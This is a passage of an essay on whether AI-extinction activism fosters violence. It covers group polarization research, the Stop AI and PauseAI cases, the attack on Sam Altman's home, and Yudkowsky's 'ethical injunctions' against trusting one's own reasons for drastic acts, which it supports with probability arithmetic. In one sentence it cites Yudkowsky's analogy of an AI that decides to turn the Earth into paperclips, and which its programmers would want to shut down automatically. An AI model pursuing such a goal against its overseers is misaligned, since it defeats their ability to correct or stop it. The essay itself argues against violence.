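Group polarization, unlike self-selection, changes people's opinions. In a classic experiment, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni had French secondary school students write down their opinions of President de Gaulle and of Americans. The students then discussed the questions in groups of four, tried to reach agreement and wrote down their own opinions again. *The Group as a Polarizer of Attitudes* (1969) reports that the students started out fairly favourable to de Gaulle and somewhat hostile to Americans, and that discussion strengthened both attitudes.

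David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie tried something similar with political opinions in Colorado in 2005. They put about 60 people into ten small groups, some made up of liberals from Boulder and the others of conservatives from Colorado Springs. The groups discussed affirmative action, same-sex civil unions and whether the United States should sign a treaty on global warming. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007) reports that the Boulder groups became more liberal, the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative, and people within each set came to agree more. Their views shifted even in anonymous answers, so they were not just trying to please the group.

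Psychologists usually give two explanations. In a group that leans one way, most of the arguments people hear will point that way, and some will be new to them. People also like to be seen as at least as committed as those around them, so when they find that others hold stronger views than they expected, they strengthen their own. This pressure could be severe in a group that admires people for going to jail.

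Participants in both experiments talked only briefly and didn't have to act on their opinions, whereas activists may spend months together and risk arrest for one another. These conditions could make polarization stronger, but activists also hear from families, critics and newspapers, which the experiments left out and which could weaken it.

Becoming more confident after a discussion can also be reasonable. Suppose four people start with no opinion on whether a model is dangerous. Each sees the result of a different test, and each result is twice as likely if the model is dangerous as if it isn't. Each should now be 67% confident that it is. When they compare results, the odds become 2⁴ to 1, or 16 to 1, so all four should become 94% confident. But if they had all read about the same test, they should stay at 67%. A group whose members have become more certain therefore needs to ask whether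 they brought separate evidence or only repeated what they had all read. Bryan's point that groups can help people check their facts also depends on whether members bring separate evidence.

Polarization does not fit what is known of Kirchner well. Stop AI had elected a leader who wanted a more hopeful message, and Kirchner, who reportedly gave up on nonviolence, was at odds with the rest of the group. If discussion had been driving the group to extremes, we would expect its members to have moved together. Earlier conversations may have hardened his views, but nobody recorded what he thought when he joined. The case for group discussion as a cause is weaker still for Moreno-Gama, who wrote 34 messages over two years, or about one every three weeks, though he could have read far more than he wrote.

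PauseAI protected itself by excluding people who wanted to break the law. The rule was sensible, but it also made Stop AI more uniform, because the excluded people then had their own group, with nobody in it to argue that blocking doors was a bad idea in principle.

### Does activism lead to violence?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who wrote the Techdirt article, thinks predictions of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. In her view, the movement should have taken Kirchner's disappearance as a warning before the attack on Altman's home.

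Some of what she reports is alarming, such as Reichstadter writing in September 2024 that if people took precautions in proportion to the danger, many AGI developers "would have a bullet put through their head". He didn't propose to do it, and Stop AI was already calling itself nonviolent. But his remark implies that the size of the danger is enough to settle what people may do about it, and by that reasoning it is hard to see why anyone should stop at a padlock. An opponent of Operation Rescue raised much the same question about its blockades.

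Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing groups that want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. He told Goldman that ignoring people's concerns can make them resentful, as it did the Luddites, but that it would be wrong to blame violence on these groups' mere existence. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, went further and argued that nonviolent organising is needed "to give people something other than violence to do".

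So a protest group might lead frightened people towards violence or give them an alternative to it. The psychologists Sophia Moskalenko and Clark McCauley designed a questionnaire that measures activism and radicalism separately. The activism questions ask whether people would, for example, join or give money to an organisation that fights for their group's rights. The radicalism questions ask whether they would still support the organisation if it sometimes broke the law or resorted to violence. *Measuring Political Mobilization* (2009) reports that the two were related but distinct. Many people were willing to engage in activism but not to support lawbreaking or violence, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that activism is a conveyor belt to violence.

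That is mildly reassuring about PauseAI but less useful for judging Stop AI, because the questionnaire counts support for lawbreaking and support for violence together. It can't show whether someone willing to sit in a doorway is more likely to hurt people. It also measures what people say they would do, and hardly anyone who says they would support violence ever commits any.

The cases of two men can't show whether these groups make violence more likely. A researcher would need to know how often the groups' members turn violent and how often equally frightened people who join no group do, and nobody has either figure. One of the two men was never a member of either group, and the other has not been found. Some attacks connected with AI may also have nothing to do with extinction. In April 2026, for example, somebody shot at the home of an Indianapolis councilman and left a note that read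 "no data centers".

If warnings of extinction do drive a few people to violence, that would be a good reason to word them carefully, but it wouldn't make them false. An accurate forecast of disaster could upset a vulnerable person as much as an inaccurate one.

### Rules, money and outside critics

Stop AI had some safeguards in November 2025, and several of them worked. Its most determined member didn't control the money, and the person who did refused to hand it over. The group required members to be nonviolent and expelled a founder who broke that rule. It then warned the police and the companies it was protesting against, which must have been hard for people who thought those companies were about to kill everyone. Even City Journal, which is scathing about the group, credits it with raising the alarm.

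Stop AI could have responded faster. Members called the police soon after the alleged assault, but when nothing came of it, they dealt with the matter privately for several days. They talked to Kirchner as late as Thursday evening and didn't think he was an immediate threat, but by Friday morning he had gone. People who have worked closely with someone are badly placed to judge how dangerous he has become, so it would be better to decide in advance what happens when a member renounces nonviolence, and to have someone outside the group judge the danger.

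The group's answer to Moreno-Gama's question on its forum was correct, but it had a similar limit. The ban kept talk of violence off the forum, and it also meant that when he went quiet, nobody there could notice what he did next. A moderator who gets such a question could ask why the person wants to know, and pass on anything worrying to someone who can help.

PauseAI US has much stricter rules. Its volunteers sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and obey the law. Organisers vet the signs people bring to its protests, reject any that someone might read as hinting at violence, and assign a volunteer to keep the sidewalk clear. A group that practises civil disobedience can't adopt all of these rules, but it could adopt the ban on violent language, which would have covered Reichstadter's remark.

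Rules about conduct don't reduce overconfidence, so a group also needs critics. Deliberative polls, in which a mixed sample of citizens discuss balanced briefing papers with a moderator, don't show the consistent polarization that like-minded groups do, which suggests that it helps to include people who disagree. Stop AI could invite somebody who shares its fear of AI but opposes blockades to argue against each blockade before members commit to it. The group already had friendly critics, but critics can find a flaw in an argument more easily than they can see what is happening to a friend. After Kirchner vanished, one of the group's advisers wrote that he and the organisers had been pushing back on some matters, but that he had not expected this.

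Members could also write down, on the day they join, how likely they think extinction is and what would lower that estimate. A year later, they could compare it with their current estimate and list what they had learned since. Someone who has gone from 30% to 90% and can point to new test results has a reason for the change. If she can point only to a year of meetings, she should go back to something near 30% before deciding whether to lock a door.

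## Eliezer Yudkowsky's case against trusting one's own reasons for drastic acts

A protest group's rules can do little about someone who has left the group or never joined. A person who decides alone to take drastic action has only their own judgment to check that decision. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued since 2008 that people in this position shouldn't trust their judgment, however good their reasons seem.

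Yudkowsky says this even though he thinks the danger from AI is grave. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares, its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that on April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as a joke, that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity obviously wasn't going to work out how to make AI safe. If a high estimate of extinction risk were enough to justify drastic lawbreaking, few people would have a stronger justification than he does.

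### Why a noble reason can be a warning sign

In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky starts with revolutions. Rebels often believe they are morally better than the corrupt people in power, then become corrupt when they win. He thinks evolution explains this. People who look selfish have trouble gaining power, and the easiest way to look unselfish is to believe sincerely that you are, as the Alignment Forum's *Ethical injunction* also explains. So our ancestors did well if they sincerely meant to rule for everyone's good but, once in charge, used their power for their own benefit.

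If that is right, people will tend to think "everyone would be better off if I broke the rules and took charge" whether or not it is true, so having the thought is poor evidence for it. Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware". His evolutionary story is hard to test, but the argument depends only on the weaker claim that people often reach such conclusions wrongly, and history has plenty of examples. The heads of an AI company who think humanity will be safest if they build AGI first fit this description better than protesters sitting in the company's doorway, because they stand to gain far more power.

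His remedy is a rule against the act itself, such as a ban on cheating to seize power "even when it would provide a net benefit to the tribe". The wording sounds perverse, but he says that if the rule covered only cases where cheating *seems* beneficial, people would reply that in their case it really is.

Six days later, in *Ethical Injunctions* (2008), he called such rules ethical injunctions. They are rules against certain acts that you keep even when your own reasoning seems to show that breaking them would do good. For example, you should never murder an innocent person who has helped you, because you are far more likely to have made a mistake than the murder is to be right. He also gave a second reason for having these rules. Some kinds of act, which he calls black swan bets, usually go well but occasionally end in disaster for reasons the person never thought of.

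A person can follow an injunction and still accept that the forbidden act may sometimes be right. Yudkowsky compares this to a lottery, in which some ticket wins but nobody had good reason to buy it.

### How often the conclusion is correct

Suppose that a certain kind of drastic act is truly right on 1 occasion in 100. A thoughtful person concludes that it is right on 90% of those occasions, and on 5% of the others. Over 10,000 occasions, the act is right 100 times, and she correctly approves it 90 times. It is wrong 9,900 times, and she approves it by mistake 495 times. The share of her approvals that are correct is

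90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

She rarely misjudges whether a drastic act is right, yet when she decides that one is, she is usually wrong. Drastic acts are wrong so much more often than they are right that even with a low error rate, she approves more wrong ones than right ones.

These rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. In each row below, she still recognises 90% of the occasions when the act is right:

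| How often the act is right | How often she approves it when it is wrong | Share of approvals that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 15% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 48% |
| 1 in 100 | 20% | 4% |
| 1 in 10 | 5% | 67% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 2% |

Yudkowsky's claim about corrupted hardware implies that the figure in the middle column is higher than people think, at least for acts that would bring them power or glory. Even if she recognised every right occasion, the chance that her conclusion is correct would rise only from 15% to 17%. If another person with the same error rates independently reached the same conclusion, that chance would rise from 15% to 77%, though it would rise less if both wanted to be heroes.

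On these figures, she has a 15% chance of being right and approves 5.5 wrong acts for every right one. Acting therefore does more good than harm on average only if a right act does more than 5.5 times as much good as a wrong one does harm. With eight billion lives at stake, an act easily meets that condition if being wrong only wastes an afternoon. But if a wrong act raises the risk of extinction by as much as a right one lowers it, acting does more harm than good on average, however high the stakes are.

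### Why not correct for the bias and carry on?

Someone who understands all this might think they can account for it by lowering their confidence, allowing for unforeseen disasters, and then robbing the bank if the calculation still favours it.

Yudkowsky's main reply is that the mind correcting the faulty reasoning is the same one that produced it, so a person who wants to rob a bank will probably just choose a small one. He compares this to an AI that has just decided to turn the Earth into paperclips. Its programmers would want it to shut down automatically rather than consider whether paperclips were still a good idea in light of their warnings. He also advises deciding whether you have outgrown a rule before you are tempted to break it. He notices that people who think they are cleverer than their ethics always want looser rules. Someone whose new understanding of AI releases them from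 the rule that was in their way therefore has reason to be suspicious of that understanding.

But Yudkowsky isn't sure that any injunction should be absolute. He considers the Norwegian saboteurs who sank the ferry *Hydro* during the Second World War to keep heavy water from Germany's nuclear programme. The ferry's watchman caught Knut Haukelid and his companions on board, believed they were escaping the Gestapo, and let them stay. Haukelid thought about warning him but only shook his hand. By Yudkowsky's account, 18 people died. The sabotage comes very close to killing an innocent person who has helped you, and Yudkowsky thinks Germany probably wouldn't have got the bomb anyway, but he "can't say a word against it".

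That is a large concession, but it applies less clearly to a lone activist. Haukelid was at war, and his superiors in London had approved the sinking, so he wasn't relying only on his own theory of what would save the world.

Yudkowsky also discusses the philosophical case in which you can stop a train from killing five people only by pushing one innocent person in front of it. He suggests replying that no human can be as certain as the story requires, then admits that this seems to him like a dodge. It may be a dodge in a philosophy seminar, where the teacher can stipulate that pushing the person will work, but nobody can stipulate that an attack on an AI company will work.

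### Airstrikes in TIME magazine

Yudkowsky's critics find all this hard to reconcile with an article he published in TIME on March 29, 2023, whose forum version is titled *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. He wrote that if AI development went ahead, "everyone will die". He argued that engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody would survive this one to learn from it. He called for an international shutdown of large AI training runs, with states using force if necessary to uphold it. He wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange.

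He returned to the article in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), complaining that opponents had invented quotations in which he called for bombing data centres. He says he meant governments defending a ban they had already agreed on, not a man with a truck bomb. In a well-run country, he argues, people can predict when the state will use force and avoid it. People who pay their taxes, for example, aren't arrested for tax evasion, but private violence has no such rules. Yudkowsky wants Sam Altman to have nothing to fear except the law, which would forbid him and everyone else to build superintelligence.

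Some forum readers thought Yudkowsky's proposal for airstrikes came from the kind of reasoning people ought to distrust. One commenter on the TIME article took a prominent person's call for pre-emptive strikes, even on nuclear powers, as a sign that people should get serious about rejecting such naive calculations. The objection has some merit, but several governments would have to agree to Yudkowsky's proposal before anyone acted on it, whereas a man with a firebomb can act without persuading anyone.

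Government leaders have the same corrupted hardware as everyone else, though, and controlling the world's AI chips would give them a great deal of power. Yudkowsky answers that some people in the 1940s and 1950s wrongly thought that only a world dictatorship could stop every country from getting nuclear weapons.

Commenters on the 2026 essay also questioned whether states deserve special treatment in the argument. One, who lives in Russia, said that some governments write laws that everybody is bound to break, so that they can punish whoever they like. Another mentioned the English Civil War, in which Parliament fought the king in the name of rules that he was violating. Force between countries can also be predictable without being lawful. Yudkowsky would warn North Korea before striking an unmonitored data centre there, but the strike might still be unlawful if North Korea had never signed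 the treaty. His distinction works best in the case that prompted the essay, because Altman could not have protected his home from a firebomb by following any rule.

### What they said after the attack

Yudkowsky published that essay three days after the attack on Altman's home in April 2026. He ended it with the hope of saving everyone, "Sam Altman too".

Other prominent figures condemned the attack. Anthony Aguirre called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Goldman that she had been on her way to a peaceful demonstration in Washington when it happened, and contrasted the attack with "democratic change through democratic means". PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) argued that without organised, peaceful movements, desperate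 people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz said in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that political violence is ineffective and "would be immoral even if it were effective".

A sceptic can reply that they would have said this whatever they privately thought, because any link to a firebomb would damage their cause. The 2008 essays are better evidence of what Yudkowsky believes, because he wrote them before OpenAI existed and when he had no attacker to disown.

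Some people in Silicon Valley accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence anyway, the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports. The investor Garry Tan, in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, called the attack "the predictable endpoint of an ideology" and said the suspect was a PauseAI member, which PauseAI denies. But if fearing AI predictably led to violence, there would be much more of it. More than 50,000 people signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, and hardly any of them have attacked anyone.

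### Is it inconsistent to fear extinction and reject violence?

Tan objects to what the belief causes. Other critics say the belief logically commits people to violence, so anyone who holds it and stays peaceful must be insincere or confused. In an online debate about why violence against AI labs is taboo, one participant made a cautious version of this argument. They said they weren't calling for violence, but that if the probability of doom is very high, anything that prevents or slows it has enough expected value to be worth pursuing. Refusing even to discuss violence therefore seemed inconsistent to them.

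Yudkowsky says some people conclude that the danger from AI can't be real, since believing in it might justify violence. He calls this reasoning deranged. It is bad reasoning, because whether the danger is real doesn't depend on what anyone might do to stop it.

The charge of inconsistency depends on the assumptions that violence would reduce the risk and that any act is permissible if it reduces the risk enough. A person who rejects either assumption can think extinction almost certain and still consistently oppose violence.

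Yudkowsky's 2026 essay mostly argues that violence wouldn't prevent an AI catastrophe. He writes that if Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, Google would replace him, and that if one company collapsed, its rivals would buy its chips. Closing 5% of AI research wouldn't save 5% of humanity, in his view, because everyone would still die, just a little later. He compares violence to killing puppies because your child has cancer. Killing puppies doesn't cure cancer, so it makes no difference whether you are 10% or 99.9% sure of the diagnosis.

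Commenters thought the comparison with puppies made the argument too easy. They said Altman does have some influence on AI, so a closer comparison would be with someone who attacks smokers to prevent cancer. They added that a delay of some months might allow time for a treaty or a breakthrough in safety research. One commenter who had reviewed the research on protest was 80% confident that violent protests don't work and 90% confident that peaceful ones do, and gave a 40% chance that violent ones backfire. Another doubted the research, arguing that few academics would want to publish a paper showing that violence works.

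Violence would probably fail, partly because it makes a coalition for a treaty harder to build. But this answer is incomplete because it depends on the circumstances, and a frightened person may think they have found the one target that matters. Yudkowsky therefore needs to reject the second assumption too. According to one commenter, when people on Twitter asked him whether terrorism would be worthwhile if it worked, he denied having said that it would be and linked to his 2008 essay.

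One reason to reject it is that people have to be able to trust each other, perhaps most of all when the danger is extreme. A treaty on AI would need governments and companies to negotiate with people who fear AI, and they won't if those people might turn to violence whenever their estimates of the danger rise. LessWrong's *Ethical injunction* illustrates the point with a priest who hears a murderer's plans in confession. Breaking his silence would save a life, but if priests were known to make that exception, murderers wouldn't confess, and he would never have heard the plan.

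The other reason is that an exception for high stakes would defeat the purpose of a rule against violence. Suppose an activist adopts the rule "no violence unless it would save at least a million lives in expectation". With eight billion lives at stake, she needs only to convince herself that an attack would lower the risk of extinction by one part in 8,000. Nobody can measure a change that small, so nobody can prove her wrong. The rule would therefore mostly restrain people who aren't very worried about AI.

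### Does the same rule forbid a sit-in?

Yudkowsky's examples of acts to rule out include murder, bank robbery, seizing power and deceiving yourself. They don't include sit-ins, and his reasons apply to those only weakly. A protester who sits in a doorway gains little power beyond her friends' admiration, and she may spend a week in jail for it. A sit-in could still do serious harm, for instance by delaying help for someone inside who needed an ambulance, but the police can cut protesters' chains to clear the doorway.

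The arithmetic is also different for sit-ins. Suppose they are right on one occasion in three. If a person with the original error rates decides that a sit-in is right, she will be correct 90% of the time. Even if enthusiasm leads her to approve 20% of the wrong ones, she will be correct 69% of the time. One in three is a guess, and someone who thinks illegal protest is hardly ever right will get a much lower figure. But it would be strange to use the same base rate for sit-ins as for killings.

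She could still adopt a stricter rule because it is easier to keep. PauseAI's rule, "obey the law", has a fairly clear boundary, and so does "never hurt or threaten anyone". "Don't be too disruptive" has no clear boundary, so she would have to interpret it when she was most tempted to stretch it. A group that allows sit-ins therefore needs to write down beforehand what else it allows.

Yudkowsky's claim that stopping one company won't stop AI is a bigger problem for Stop AI than his injunctions are. The claim applies to padlocking a company's doors as much as to firebombing its offices, and it counts against any sit-in meant to keep OpenAI from working. It might not count against a sit-in meant to win support for a treaty, because people sitting on the ground don't frighten the public as arson does. Research showing that peaceful protest works would be somewhat encouraging, although "peaceful"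 covers lawful marches as well as blockades.

Even a hopeless sit-in might be worthwhile. In *Futile Resistance*, Flanigan argues that victims who can't stop an attacker may resist anyway, because resistance is a form of protest and a fitting way to reject the wrong. A protester who expects AI companies to ignore her could make the same argument, if the companies really are wronging her. Flanigan's argument also shows why people who condemn violence shouldn't rest their case on its futility. If futile resistance is sometimes justified, they have to explain what else is wrong with throwing a firebomb.

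### Passivity has its own excuses

The philosopher Michael Huemer distrusts much political action, not only violence. Econlib quotes his paper "In Praise of Passivity", in which he compares voters, activists and political leaders to medieval doctors, whose simple theories led to remedies that were mostly useless or harmful. He argues that nobody understands society well enough to repair it, so the wisest course is often to stop trying.

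Huemer's argument is much broader than Yudkowsky's first worry because it concerns people's knowledge rather than their motives. It counts as much against lobbying Congress for Yudkowsky's treaty as against chaining a door.

It is also unclear what passivity would mean for AI. The economist Bryan Caplan, discussing the paper at Econlib, points out that trying to solve society's problems is the status quo, so Huemer isn't defending it. A company that sets out to transform the world with systems it doesn't fully understand looks somewhat like the medieval doctor. But stopping the company would take a new law, and Huemer is wary of those too. Some simple precautions did work in the Middle Ages. From 1377 the city of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, made travellers from places with plague wait a month before entering, centuries before anyone knew what caused the disease. A pause in AI development would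 be more like that quarantine than like bloodletting. Huemer himself wrote in 2020 that our species will die from ignoring dangers that don't yet look imminent, so he can't think that doing nothing is always safe.

People can also rationalise obedience, because it is comfortable to believe that your duty is to stay at home. Yudkowsky's theory allows for this. He imagines creatures with the opposite bias, who overestimate how much their selfish acts harm others. They would need a rule telling them to help themselves more often, or they would refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen. The rule people need depends on which way they tend to err, and the same people may be too willing to seize power but too reluctant to risk arrest.

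Suppose again that sit-ins are right on one occasion in three, but that people recognise only 30% of those occasions because they fear arrest, and still approve 5% of the wrong ones. Over 300 occasions, they sit in 40 times and are right 30 times, or 75%. They stay at home 260 times and are right 190 times, or 73%. On these figures, the person who stays at home has about as much reason for self-doubt as the person who goes.

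The figures are very different for murder. At the rates in the first example, someone who decides against it is wrong about once in a thousand times. A person can therefore reasonably refuse ever to reconsider violence and still keep an open mind about sit-ins. It also follows that an engineer who is worried about her AI company's work can't use Yudkowsky's argument to excuse her silence, because speaking up is nothing like murder and keeping quiet protects her salary.
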